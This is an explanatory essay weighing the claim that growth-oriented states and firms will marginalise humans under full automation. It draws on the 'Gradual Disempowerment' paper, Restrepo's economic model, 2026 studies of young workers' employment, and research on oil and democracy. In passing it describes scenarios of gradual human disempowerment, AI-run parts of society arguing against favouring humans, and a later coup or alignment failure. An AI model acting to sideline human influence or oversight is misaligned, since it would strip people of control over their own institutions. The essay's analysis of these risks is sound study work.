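# Will growth-oriented states and firms marginalise humans?

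## The claim and what it assumes

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, believes that governments and companies will start to push people aside once machines can do the work that people do now. In an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, he said that the most growth-oriented institutions will have an interest in marginalising humans "to some extent", because from their point of view humans will be like "meddlesome parasites".

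The phrase is shorthand for how the people and systems that run an institution would weigh their options, since an institution has no feelings. Duvenaud imagines a future in which most people have no job and live on property they own or on payments from the state. They add nothing to output, but they vote, protest and lobby for a large share of national income or for expensive protection of their interests. To an official or manager whose task is expansion, such people are a cost and an obstacle. Duvenaud expects the machine-run parts of society to argue against them on moral grounds too, saying that favouring humans over other kinds of mind is mere prejudice.

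A *growth-oriented institution* is a state or firm whose decisions mainly favour growth in its own output, revenue or power, whatever its stated purpose. To *marginalise* people is to reduce their share of resources, their influence over decisions, or both. Under this broad definition, a government that keeps everyone comfortable but stops listening to them has marginalised them. A *welfare claim* is any entitlement to income, services, land or protection that people hold without giving work in return. Examples include a state pension and a retired couple's title to the land under their house.

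### Why institutions serve people

The reasoning behind Duvenaud's remark comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper he wrote with five others in January 2025. The paper starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly produce outcomes people can accept, and describes two mechanisms that keep it that way.

Two things push states and firms to serve people. One is explicit control, which people exercise when they vote governments out or stop buying from firms they dislike. The other is *dependence*, an institution's need for people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, officials or customers. A finance ministry that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to fund schools and hospitals even if nobody in the ministry cares about the pupils or patients. Kulveit and colleagues call this effect implicit alignment, extending a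 term from AI research for systems that pursue the goals their operators intend to institutions that produce what people want.

Duvenaud's argument rests mainly on states' dependence on their citizens. He told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three hundred years because they needed them, and because freedom, private property and self-determination turned out to be the best way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said, and even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers.

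Automation clearly makes states and firms less dependent on people. It can also weaken people's explicit control over them, through spending and voting, though less directly. Shoppers' influence on firms depends on how much they can spend, and most of them get their money from wages. Kulveit and colleagues use a figure of about 60% for the *labour share* in the United States, the fraction of national income paid for work. If that income went to the owners of machines, firms would respond more to the owners' tastes and less to everyone else's. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. The nearest thing today is a *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from sources other than taxing its people, such as oil.

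Protest could lose force too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Canadian truckers protested against a vaccine rule by parking in the capital and sounding their horns for weeks. Duvenaud says that in future nobody will have a truck to park. He adds that governments would also have more protest to fear. People whose only income is a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everybody, could get richer only by persuading the state to pay their group more, and they would have all day to do it. He thinks governments would find this intolerable and curb the freedom to agitate.

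Losses in one area then spread to the others. A firm that replaces its workers gains money, which it can use to lobby for laws and shape opinion in favour of replacing more of them. Kulveit and colleagues describe the resulting growth incentives as "untethered" from any need to ensure that people flourish. They think the process could end in an irreversible loss of human influence, which they class as an existential catastrophe.

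Kulveit and colleagues also published a shorter version at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting experiments. Support for the mechanism therefore has to come from history, economics and political science. Duvenaud calls himself an amateur in such fields and says he gave the interview partly because he hoped to provoke specialists into doing better.

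### What the claim asks of the machines

Most warnings about advanced AI describe a sudden loss of control, in which systems with goals of their own outmanoeuvre the people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require AI systems to seek power in this way. Duvenaud goes further and assumes, for the sake of argument, that every AI system does what its operator tells it, so the danger comes from what operators have reason to ask for.

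His example is surgery. Once a machine operates more safely than any human, a hospital that puts a human surgeon in charge exposes its patients to unnecessary risk, and a hospital director who loves people will choose the machine for their sake. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026) gives a commercial example, in which a firm called "Hammer Co." replaces its workers. This can happen without anyone at the firm disliking the staff, because an owner who keeps paying workers will lose customers if a rival makes the same hammers without a payroll.

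Subramanyam Sahoo applies the claim to government in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means machines that match people across nearly all mental work.) In Sahoo's account, officials come to see human deliberation as a slow and costly bottleneck, so they delegate decisions to machines. People who no longer deliberate lose the skill and can't contest what the machines decide, though they keep their votes and formal authority. Like the account by Kulveit and colleagues, Sahoo's does not depend on malice or a sudden jump in capability.

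Obedient AI systems would presumably also work for ordinary citizens and warn them of what was coming. Duvenaud regards this as the best reason for hope, but he has two doubts. People can see a disaster approaching and still fail to coordinate against it, as they did before the First World War. And a government may not let its citizens have AI that acts entirely in their interests. Almost everyone agrees that a model should refuse to help build a bomb, but a government might also want it to refuse to help organise a very effective protest.

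He says the most likely course is some gradual loss of influence followed by something faster, such as a coup or a failure of alignment, rather than a slow slide alone. He estimates a 70% to 80% chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100. That figure should not serve as a probability for the claim about institutions, because it covers all those routes together and depends heavily on his values. He would put the chance of a bad outcome at only 5% or 10% if he thought a future of flourishing competition, with or without humans, was good in itself.

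### How far people could fall

The claim is about what would happen under or near *full automation*, when machines can do nearly all valuable work better or more cheaply than people. It could be right whether that happens in ten years or in a hundred.

The claim covers two outcomes, one much worse than the other. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which humans' share of influence falls but people stay well off, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which people lose the means to meet basic needs. To illustrate the first, suppose people receive all of an economy's income today, the economy grows a hundredfold, and their share drops to 5%. They would have five times as much income as before, but very little say in where the other 95% goes.

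Duvenaud expects the relative kind to come first and perhaps to last a long time, with cheap, good services and the average person living in something like a luxury apartment. In his account, the danger to life comes later, when the machine economy has doubled enough times that some basic resource, such as land or power, runs short. Much of the disagreement about his claim arises because people are discussing different outcomes, since a person can think the first nearly certain and the second far-fetched.

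### Do institutions serve people now?

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that societal systems are "fairly aligned" with human preferences. They do little to prove it, and some evidence counts against it. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when a majority of citizens disagrees with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally loses. An economy's need for skilled workers doesn't reliably produce skills either. In the international survey of adult skills, the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023.

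In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues say they are claiming only that present systems have some alignment with human preferences and that AI threatens it. They do not claim that these systems fully satisfy human preferences, or that they are just or ethical. This limited claim is much easier to defend than the claim that the systems are "fairly aligned", because any positive amount of alignment can shrink. It also makes the warning less dramatic, because the worse institutions treat people today, the less people have to lose from automation.

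Duvenaud already grants much of the sceptic's case. He told 80,000 Hours that human control over states is already very weak, and that this has not mattered much because every form of government has needed people. His position depends on something like the finding of Gilens and Page, because losing work is so alarming only if votes explain rather little of why states look after people. If votes alone explained it, citizens who lost their jobs would still be safe as long as they kept their votes.

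But the evidence can also count against him. Where citizens have little control and still live well, a natural explanation is that the country depends on their labour. Where such citizens live badly even though the country needs their labour, that dependence has evidently not protected them, and losing it would change less than he supposes.

The sceptic's objection also weakens the hope that societies will notice the problem and correct it. Kulveit and colleagues and Sahoo all describe a decline in people's ability to push back, which presumes that people have a fair amount of that ability to begin with. If legislatures and the press already fail to fix problems that everyone can see, that ability is already weak before the decline begins. If the objection is right, marginalisation is more likely, but AI is less of a turning point.

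### Four steps

The remark about parasites is too vague to test. Restating it as a chain of four propositions makes it testable, and each proposition could be false even if the other three are true.

1. *Dependence falls.* As machines approach full automation, states and firms need far fewer people in any role. This fails if enough work remains that only people can do, or that others will pay to have a person do.

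2. *Competition rewards institutions that spend less on people.* The mechanism is *selection*, the process by which institutions that compete badly shrink, disappear or copy their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues rely on it when they write that decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose their place to those who do not. A monopolist, or a state with no dangerous neighbour, feels little of this pressure. Rivals can also agree to restrain themselves, and Duvenaud names coordination of that sort as the main way out.

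3. *The saving is large enough to matter.* If a comfortable life for everyone cost one-thousandth of output, a state that abolished it would gain one-thousandth on its rivals, and almost any other difference between them would count for more. Duvenaud allows that keeping humans alive may be very cheap. The bill does include more than money, though. A government that has to win public consent before it builds or deploys anything also pays in delay.

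4. *People's legal and political claims fail to prevent it.* Property rights, constitutions and elections would all have to give way, or lose their force while remaining on paper. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not go on collecting some small rent indefinitely.

The full claim requires all four steps to be true. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 24%, so a reader can find every step plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely. But the steps are not independent, and this matters most for the last one. A strike is a threat only when someone needs the strikers' labour, and a tax revolt only when the state depends on the protesters' taxes. So if machines take over nearly all work, existing rights are less likely to hold.

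The weaker outcome, relative disempowerment, requires fewer assumptions. A government can take away people's influence while still paying them generously, and may even do so to keep them quiet. The size of the welfare bill therefore hardly matters for this political kind of relative disempowerment. The argument depends instead on whether governments still need people and, if they don't, whether people's political rights survive.

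## What human work is worth when machines can do it

States and firms spend money on people's skills partly because they expect to get it back through higher tax revenue or profits. If machines could do the same work, that return would shrink, and the rest of Duvenaud's argument depends on how much.

### The return on schooling

The figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose that schooling one person costs the state $150,000 and raises what that person produces by $30,000 a year over a 40-year career. At a tax rate of 30%, the state collects an extra $9,000 a year. Money that arrives later is worth less than money now. If the state discounts future revenue by 4% a year, the extra tax is worth about $178,000 today, or about $28,000 more than the schooling cost.

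If competition from machines cuts the gain to $10,000 a year, the state collects an extra $3,000 a year, worth about $59,000 today, and the investment no longer pays. The state breaks even at a gain of about $25,300 a year, so a fall of only a sixth from the original level would wipe out its profit. The table also shows the worker's share, assuming the worker earns the whole gain and keeps what is left after tax.

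| Yearly gain in output | Years the gain lasts | Worth to the state | Worth to the worker | Worth to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 40 | $178,000 | $416,000 | $594,000 |
| $10,000 | 40 | $59,000 | $139,000 | $198,000 |
| $30,000 | 15 | $100,000 | $233,000 | $334,000 |

In every row, the schooling is worth more to the state and the worker together than the $150,000 it costs. But when the gain is $10,000, neither would recover the cost alone. A state that considered only its own revenue would therefore stop paying for schooling that still made the country richer.

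In the last row, machines take over the work after 15 years and the state gets back only $100,000, even though the skill kept its full value until then. A child who starts school at six in 2026 will turn 65 in 2085. A finance ministry that expects full automation well before that date has a reason to cut school budgets while the economy still needs skilled people.

No real government decides on schools by this calculation alone, because parents vote and the calculation leaves out whatever schooling saves on benefits and health care. But the more a government cares about growth and revenue, the more the calculation matters. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that investors would reason the same way about universities and other institutions that develop people's skills. He said there would be "no alpha in humans", using the finance term for a return above the market's.

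### Restrepo's model of full automation

The size of the return depends on what wages would be once machines could do everything. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) builds a mathematical model of such an economy. Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic.

In the model, either people or computers can do any kind of work, and each kind has its own exchange rate, α, the amount of computing that replaces one unit of human labour:

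*work done = human labour + computing ÷ α*

Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, so that enough computing can replace anyone. This includes people in physical jobs, because he counts the energy and machinery those jobs need as part of "computing". He also assumes that the supply of computing grows without limit.

He then divides work into two kinds. Essential work, which he calls bottleneck work, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. If it doesn't, its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, moving goods, doing science and defending the country. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without becoming ruinously expensive. He suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges, and adds that academic economics may belong there too.

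His first result is that machines end up doing all the essential work, though people may do some of it alongside them. The number of people is roughly fixed, so relying on them alone for any essential work would limit the economy's growth. The price of that work would rise until using computing for it became worthwhile. People may remain the only ones doing some supplementary work.

This changes how people and machines combine. Today each makes the other more productive, so better machines tend to raise the value of the worker who uses them. Once machines do all the essential work, people and computing simply add up. In the simplest case, where all work is essential, output is

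*Y = A × (Q + H)*

where *Q* is the supply of computing, *H* is all human skill measured by the computing needed to replace it, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing. An extra worker is worth exactly as much as the computing that worker saves.

The cost of automating a job therefore limits what it pays. If it takes $40,000 of computing a year to do an accountant's job, no employer will pay an accountant more than that. People in supplementary work that hasn't been automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise employers would replace them. So the jobs that remain after full automation can provide a steady income, but their pay can't keep up with economic growth.

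The model also implies that workers' pay depends on how much software improves in their own field compared with others. If software became twice as efficient at every task, each unit of computing would produce twice as much and wages would not change. If it became more efficient only at accountancy, accountants' pay would fall.

The labour share is *H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*), where *H* is human skill and *Q* is computing, so it shrinks towards zero as computing grows. Suppose each amounts to 100 units, so that people earn half of national income. After computing has doubled seven times, to 12,800 units, people earn less than 1% of it, even if nobody's wage has fallen.

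Restrepo's figures suggest the world is a long way from that point. He puts the capacity of all today's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second, citing a 2023 estimate, and that of one human brain at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure for the brain, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of those computers, and computing capacity would have to double about 16 times to match them. The comparison is rough, because copying someone's work might take far less computing than copying their brain. But he also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make human capacity negligible on any plausible estimate.

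### Would wages collapse?

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without advanced AI and produced as people do now, they would earn what they earned before. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them there would raise the economy's output. No such gains would remain in competitive markets, so total wages outside the zone must be at least as high as before.

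This guarantee covers only the total, so some workers can lose a great deal while others gain. It also assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce things in the economy. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if production needs other limited resources, since the people in the zone would have to outbid the machine economy for them. He thinks the damage would be small, partly because advanced AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He also argues that the combined total of wages and returns to land would still rise, which would help landowners but may not help renters.

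Other economists expect worse. *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, by the journalist Chris Dorrell, describes a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough. But wages collapse if there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do and machines reach it. They can collapse earlier if automation outpaces investment in equipment and buildings, because there is then too much labour for the capital available.

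Restrepo finds that wages also depend on the path to full automation. If computing is scarce, machines take over gradually, workers move to harder tasks and total wages climb steadily. If software is the constraint instead, each breakthrough automates a whole block of work at once, and the pay of people with that skill can drop suddenly. People whose work the software can't yet do earn large premiums until their last task is automated. This second path makes long training risky, since students can't know how long a premium will last.

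The disagreement about wages matters less than it seems, though, for whether states and firms would still depend on human work. In Restrepo's hopeful version, most people may still have jobs, and together they earn at least as much as they do now. But he writes that "we would not be missed" in the AGI world, because output would barely change if half of these people stopped working.

### Comparative advantage

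The best-known objection to predictions of mass unemployment is David Ricardo's nineteenth-century principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 legal briefs or give 10 haircuts, while a person can write one brief or give one haircut. The machine is far better at both, but in the six minutes it takes to give a haircut, it could write ten briefs. A person giving a haircut could have written only one brief in that time. The machine's owner therefore does better to keep it writing briefs and buy haircuts from people, as long as a haircut sells for less than ten briefs.

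The example also shows how little the principle guarantees. A barber can charge at most the value of the six minutes of machine time saved, the same ceiling Restrepo puts on wages. Nor does the principle ensure that any essential work will depend on people. Restrepo points out that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the large one makes both goods and sets their relative price. The small one can still sell its labour, but the large one could manage without it.

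Duvenaud accepts the principle and says people would in theory be employable at some wage, but he replies that it leaves out the cost of dealing with them. If a barber's haircut saves 50 cents of machine time, but booking, insuring and checking the barber costs 60 cents, the owner won't hire the barber even for free. He adds that people are unreliable, and that firms don't want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, goes further and says that once firms have redesigned their factories and offices around machines, a person's work would have negative value, because it would slow everything down and introduce errors that the machines then had to correct.

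Restrepo's model assumes that adding a person never costs anything beyond the wage. This is a real gap, and it is most serious in fast, tightly linked work such as running a power grid. It matters less for jobs that stand on their own, such as cutting hair. Machines could also lower the extra costs of employing people by taking over much of the booking and checking involved.

The example of the 12-year-olds is weaker than it seems. Countries passed laws against child labour because employers did want to hire children, who were cheap and useful in mills and mines. The example does show that a society can bar a whole class of people from certain work, and enforce the ban even when an employer and a worker would both like to ignore it. Duvenaud expects adults to be barred in the same way, like the surgeons in his hospital example.

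His reply also applies only to trade between people and machines. People could still cut one another's hair and teach one another's children without having to persuade a machine-run firm to employ them. Such an economy could keep many people busy, provided they had land, energy and tools, but it would do little to make a growing institution need them.

### A wage people can live on

A positive wage can still be too low to live on. If the computing that replaces a worker costs $4 a day, the worker can find a job at just under $4, which won't cover food and rent of $15. Wiblin thinks machines will eventually do everything people can do for less than it costs to feed a person.

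Cheap machines alone would not push wages below the cost of living. Growing and delivering food is work, so machines that make all work cheap should also make food cheap. This is why total wages hold up in Restrepo's model. Wages fall below the cost of living only if pay falls while some necessity stays scarce, because machines can't make more of it and the machine economy uses it too. Land and energy are the obvious candidates. If data centres can pay more for electricity than farms or households, the cost of living rises even if no one's wage falls. The wage argument therefore depends on the shortage of basic resources that Duvenaud places late in his story.

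People might also keep some work because others want a person to do it. Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive much competition. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist when a machine could offer the skill of the world's best therapists at any hour, and whether parents would refuse a sick child better treatment because it lacked a human touch. In his model, a preference for people means that replacing them takes more computing.

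This reasoning works for services that people buy for their results, but less well where customers want a human to perform, as at a concert or a football match, because more computing power can't make a machine human. If people kept spending, say, a tenth of their growing incomes on such things, pay for this work would grow with the economy and the labour share would not fall to zero. Restrepo's result assumes that this doesn't happen. How much such spending would protect people depends on who has the money, since what a firm spends on electricity and chips doesn't pay human performers.

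Laws and contracts can also keep work for people. Daniel Susskind, an economist at King's College London whom Dorrell cites, thinks societies may feel morally obliged to keep a human involved in medicine and politics, though he accepts that this feeling may change as AI improves. Striking American dockworkers failed to get a total ban on automating gates, cranes and lorries, but they won protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from treating AI-generated text as source material. Both groups had bargaining power that full automation would take away. Laws that protect jobs depend on votes instead, and Senator Josh Hawley has already called for a ban on self-driving cars and trucks.

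### The labour market in 2026

So far, employment statistics show no widespread job losses from AI. The dispute is about young workers, and the most detailed evidence comes from a Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. The study ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how far language models could take over their tasks.

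Total employment in these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, this gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

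*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of their own research, begins with the reassuring finding that workers have not been widely displaced. The pattern among young workers fits an effect of AI. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them, and the falls were concentrated in occupations where workers use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI was the cause. The gap narrows when they allow for differences in education between occupations, part of it opened before ChatGPT, and it is larger in their data than in national surveys.

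A US Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion using government records. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. But hiring dropped immediately, which is odd if AI was responsible, since few firms can have reorganised their work within months.

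In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at unemployment instead and found no surge. They used data for June, July and August 2026 from the Current Population Survey, the official household survey behind the US unemployment rate. According to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026), 7.3% of graduates aged 22 to 25 who had not gone on to further study were unemployed, within the range of 6.3% to 7.8% for the summers since 2022. Their rate did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase.

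The Stanford and household-survey results can both be right. A graduate who fails to find a programming job and works in a shop instead lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. The survey also covers far fewer people than the payroll records, so it could miss a modest effect.

Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. David Deming, a Harvard economist, dates the fall to six months before ChatGPT's release and says a beginner who works from home is less worth hiring. Fairlie and Wu found some link between unemployment in 2026 and how easily people could do an occupation remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the gap they found persists after they allow for remote work, so the question is still open.

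Evidence on other groups is also mixed. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that the number of graduates in exposed occupations rose while the numbers of non-graduates and of workers under 30 fell. Unemployment among graduates from those occupations also rose by 0.55 percentage points, which suggests more people moving in and out of jobs. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026), a review of recent work, cites a study of job adverts in 110 economies. The study found that adverts for exposed occupations declined relative to others after ChatGPT, but the decline was not significantly steeper for junior posts.

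In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) found no link between exposure to language models and either job losses or job creation at American workplaces up to early 2026. Both are affiliated with micro1, an AI company. They argue that early figures make technology look worse for workers than it is, because existing firms cut jobs before new firms create them. By 1998, 42% of American payroll employees worked at firms that had opened since 1978. Esposito and Zhang also cite an estimate that about 60% of Americans in 2018 worked under job titles that didn't exist in 1940.

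That history is a good reason not to infer permanent unemployment from a few bad years for young programmers, but it is a poor guide to full automation. New jobs replaced old ones because there were always new tasks that people did better than machines. Restrepo helped develop the standard theory of that process with Daron Acemoglu. Restrepo's newer model gives a different result because its machines can also do the new tasks.

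The labour market of 2026 is far from that condition. KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment among all American workers at 4.1% in June. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had changed how many young people they employed but not their basic pay, so there is no sign yet of wages falling towards the cost of computing. Fairlie and Wu warn that graduates in 2027 and later could fare worse as firms use AI more. For now, these figures can show whether employers replace beginners when they get the chance, but not how a state or firm would treat people it no longer needed at all.

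### Cutting back on skills early

If AI is behind the fall in junior hiring, a firm can also stop producing experienced staff while it still depends on them. Beginners learn by doing simple work under supervision, and firms hand this work to machines first.

Rost and Stephany tested part of this on managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity, and told some that the tasks were standardised and others that the tasks needed judgement and knowledge of the context. They then asked whether the firm would use AI instead of hiring a beginner. Managers told that the tasks needed judgement and context were less willing to do so, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Being given difficult work seems to protect junior workers, but few firms give such work to someone in their first month.

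The managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of beginners. On balance they expected to hire fewer experienced people too, although Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more of them to supervise the machines. Firms under pressure seem more likely to expect cuts. Among firms whose revenue was falling and expected to fall further, 42% thought AI would reduce their hiring of beginners, compared with 28.5% of firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline. These are only forecasts, and managers at struggling firms may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

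*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how firms could make this mistake unintentionally. Managers see fluent output from an AI system and conclude that it has replaced a skill. They hire fewer people, and the savings appear in the accounts at once. The problems appear later, when something unusual breaks and nobody remembers why the system works as it does. Rohde offers no new data, and some of his evidence that AI is weak at programming comes from a 2025 trial, which is old for this technology.

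If machines improve quickly enough, firms will never need the missing skills. Otherwise, experienced workers will become scarce and expensive, which will give firms a reason to train people again. But each firm would rather hire someone a rival has trained, and training a new surgeon or engineer takes a decade or more. By then, machines may be good enough that firms have no reason to train anyone.

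## When the state's revenue no longer comes from working people

If wages shrink as a share of national income, the taxes on them shrink too. A government could make up the loss by taxing the owners of the machines, and might end up richer than before. But political scientists have long argued that where a government gets its money affects how it treats people.

The argument starts from the difficulty of collecting taxes. People can hide what they earn, work less, leave or riot. A ruler who needs their money gets it more easily by offering something in return, such as a parliament that controls spending. Many historians think representation grew in early modern England and France because kings needed money for wars and taxpayers demanded a say in exchange. A ruler who depends on taxes also has a financial reason to fund schools. A ruler with a large oilfield can do without all of this, because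 the price of oil doesn't depend on whether the citizens are content or literate.

Bargaining gives people influence, and the state has a reason to look after them because schooling them brings a return. Either can fail while the other continues.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that once AGI does people's work, powerful states and companies everywhere will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil and minerals to grow slowly, fight civil wars and remain authoritarian. Drago and Laine argue that resource-rich states neglect their citizens because the states' wealth doesn't come from taxing people's work.

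They expect the process to begin inside large firms. A company stops hiring beginners, then lays off junior staff, then managers, and in a few cases the board replaces even the chief executive. In their illustration, an AI system does one employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. They admit that the final stage is speculative and that regulation, unions or sceptical managers could slow the earlier ones. By the end of this scenario, power comes from owning capital, natural resources and AI. Even exceptionally talented people can no longer rise through their work, so those who already hold power keep it.

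Drago and Laine don't think this outcome is inevitable. They want technology that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, AI that acts for individual users, and stronger democratic institutions. They also want better defences against AI catastrophes, because fear of them gives governments a reason to centralise control of AI.

Duvenaud reviewed an early draft of their essays, so their agreement with him isn't independent support. Countries whose revenue already comes from something other than their people's work provide better evidence.

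### Oil and democracy

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) was one of the first careful statistical tests of the idea. Ross, a political scientist, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and scored each state's government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic. He measured reliance on oil by fuel exports as a share of national output. He tested whether that share predicted a state's score five years later, after allowing for its income, its earlier score, the Muslim share of its population, whether it belonged to the OECD (a club of mostly rich democracies) and the year.

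Countries that relied more on oil tended to be less democratic. A rise of one standard deviation in oil reliance, roughly how far a typical country is from the average, lowered a country's democracy score by 0.49 points over five years. A state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points. Reliance on other minerals had a similar effect.

Exports of food and other crops did not. Ross expected this, because farming yields little surplus for a state to seize, most of the money goes to private sellers, and farms employ far more people than oil wells. The contrast fits Duvenaud's view that people are safer when the economy needs their labour. But it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from farms employing more people and how much from the state getting less money.

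The damage was also much greater in poor countries. Ross calculated the effect on a country of 20 million people that began to export $10 billion of oil a year. It would lose 0.93 points if its average income were $800 a year, but only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

Ross then tested whether taxes explained the result. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits, goods and services were more democratic. But accounting for this reduced oil's estimated effect by only 17%, and the link with taxes weakened when he used tax data from two or three years earlier. His measure also combines company and personal taxes. A state that got most of its revenue from corporation tax on AI firms would look like a heavily taxed democracy in his data, so his result can't show what happens when a state taxes machines' owners instead of workers.

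Some of Ross's other evidence points to force and patronage. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, and ethnic tension did not explain why. He also cites Jill Crystal's history of Kuwait and Qatar, where, after the discovery of oil, rulers became less accountable to the merchants who had financed them. Crystal argues that the merchants gave up their political role in return for a share of the oil money. They grew richer but lost influence, which is relative disempowerment on a small scale.

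### Two centuries of data

Countries differ in ways nobody has measured, and Saudi Arabia might have been an autocracy even without oil. Researchers often address this problem with fixed effects, a method that compares each country with its own past. Ross tried it and reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo addressed this weakness in 2011, using data from 1800 to 2006. Their main analysis covered 163 countries and used fixed effects throughout. They found no sign that oil made countries less democratic. They also examined, one at a time, 53 states that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only eight of these states and to rise in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

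Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with the same data and reached a different conclusion. They point out that countries produced almost no oil for most of those two centuries. Before 1918, no country produced as much as $100 worth of oil per person in a year. Only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies also kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. According to one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, these expropriations raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

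This change is visible in how often countries became democratic. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil democratised at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it democratised at more than twice the rate of oil producers, or five times the rate if producers are defined by a higher threshold of $500 per person. Andersen and Ross also find the effect using Haber and Menaldo's own fixed-effects model when they let the influence of oil change in the early 1980s.

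They also object to studying the 53 states without a comparison group. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries did so faster, so the oil states' gains are little evidence that oil didn't hold them back.

Andersen and Ross make the stronger case, though their result is modest. They looked for a break after seeing Haber and Menaldo's results, and they admit that they can't prove nationalisation caused it. The size of the effect also depends heavily on when they date the break. A rise of one standard deviation in oil income, about $2,600 per person, lowers democracy over five years by one point on a 100-point scale if they date the break to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they date it to 1984. They estimate that oil accounts for at most about 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores among authoritarian producers since 1984.

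Some studies find that oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies. If AI revenue has the same effect, it is more likely to help China's government avoid democratic reform than to end elections in the United States or Europe. Individual democracies can still be vulnerable, however. Venezuela had held competitive elections for four decades before its government used oil money to help entrench itself.

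### Saudi Arabia and Norway

Saudi Arabia and Norway both have large oil industries, but they had very different governments when they found the oil.

| | Saudi Arabia | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel exports as a share of output, 1995 | 34% | 13% |
| What citizens receive | Free schooling and health care, many public jobs, no income tax on salaries | Free schooling, nearly free health care, pensions and benefits, funded largely by ordinary taxes |
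| What say they have | No national elections; the king appoints an advisory council | An elected parliament controls taxes and spending |
| What came before the oil | A kingdom founded in 1932, six years before the oil discovery of 1938 | A constitution from 1814, parliamentary government from 1884 and votes for women from 1913; the big oil find came in 1969 |

Saudi Arabia combined generosity with control when protests spread across the Arab world in 2011. The king promised about $130 billion for housing, jobs and benefits, and the interior ministry banned demonstrations. The government did both because it feared its citizens. If it had lost interest in them, it would not have spent the money.

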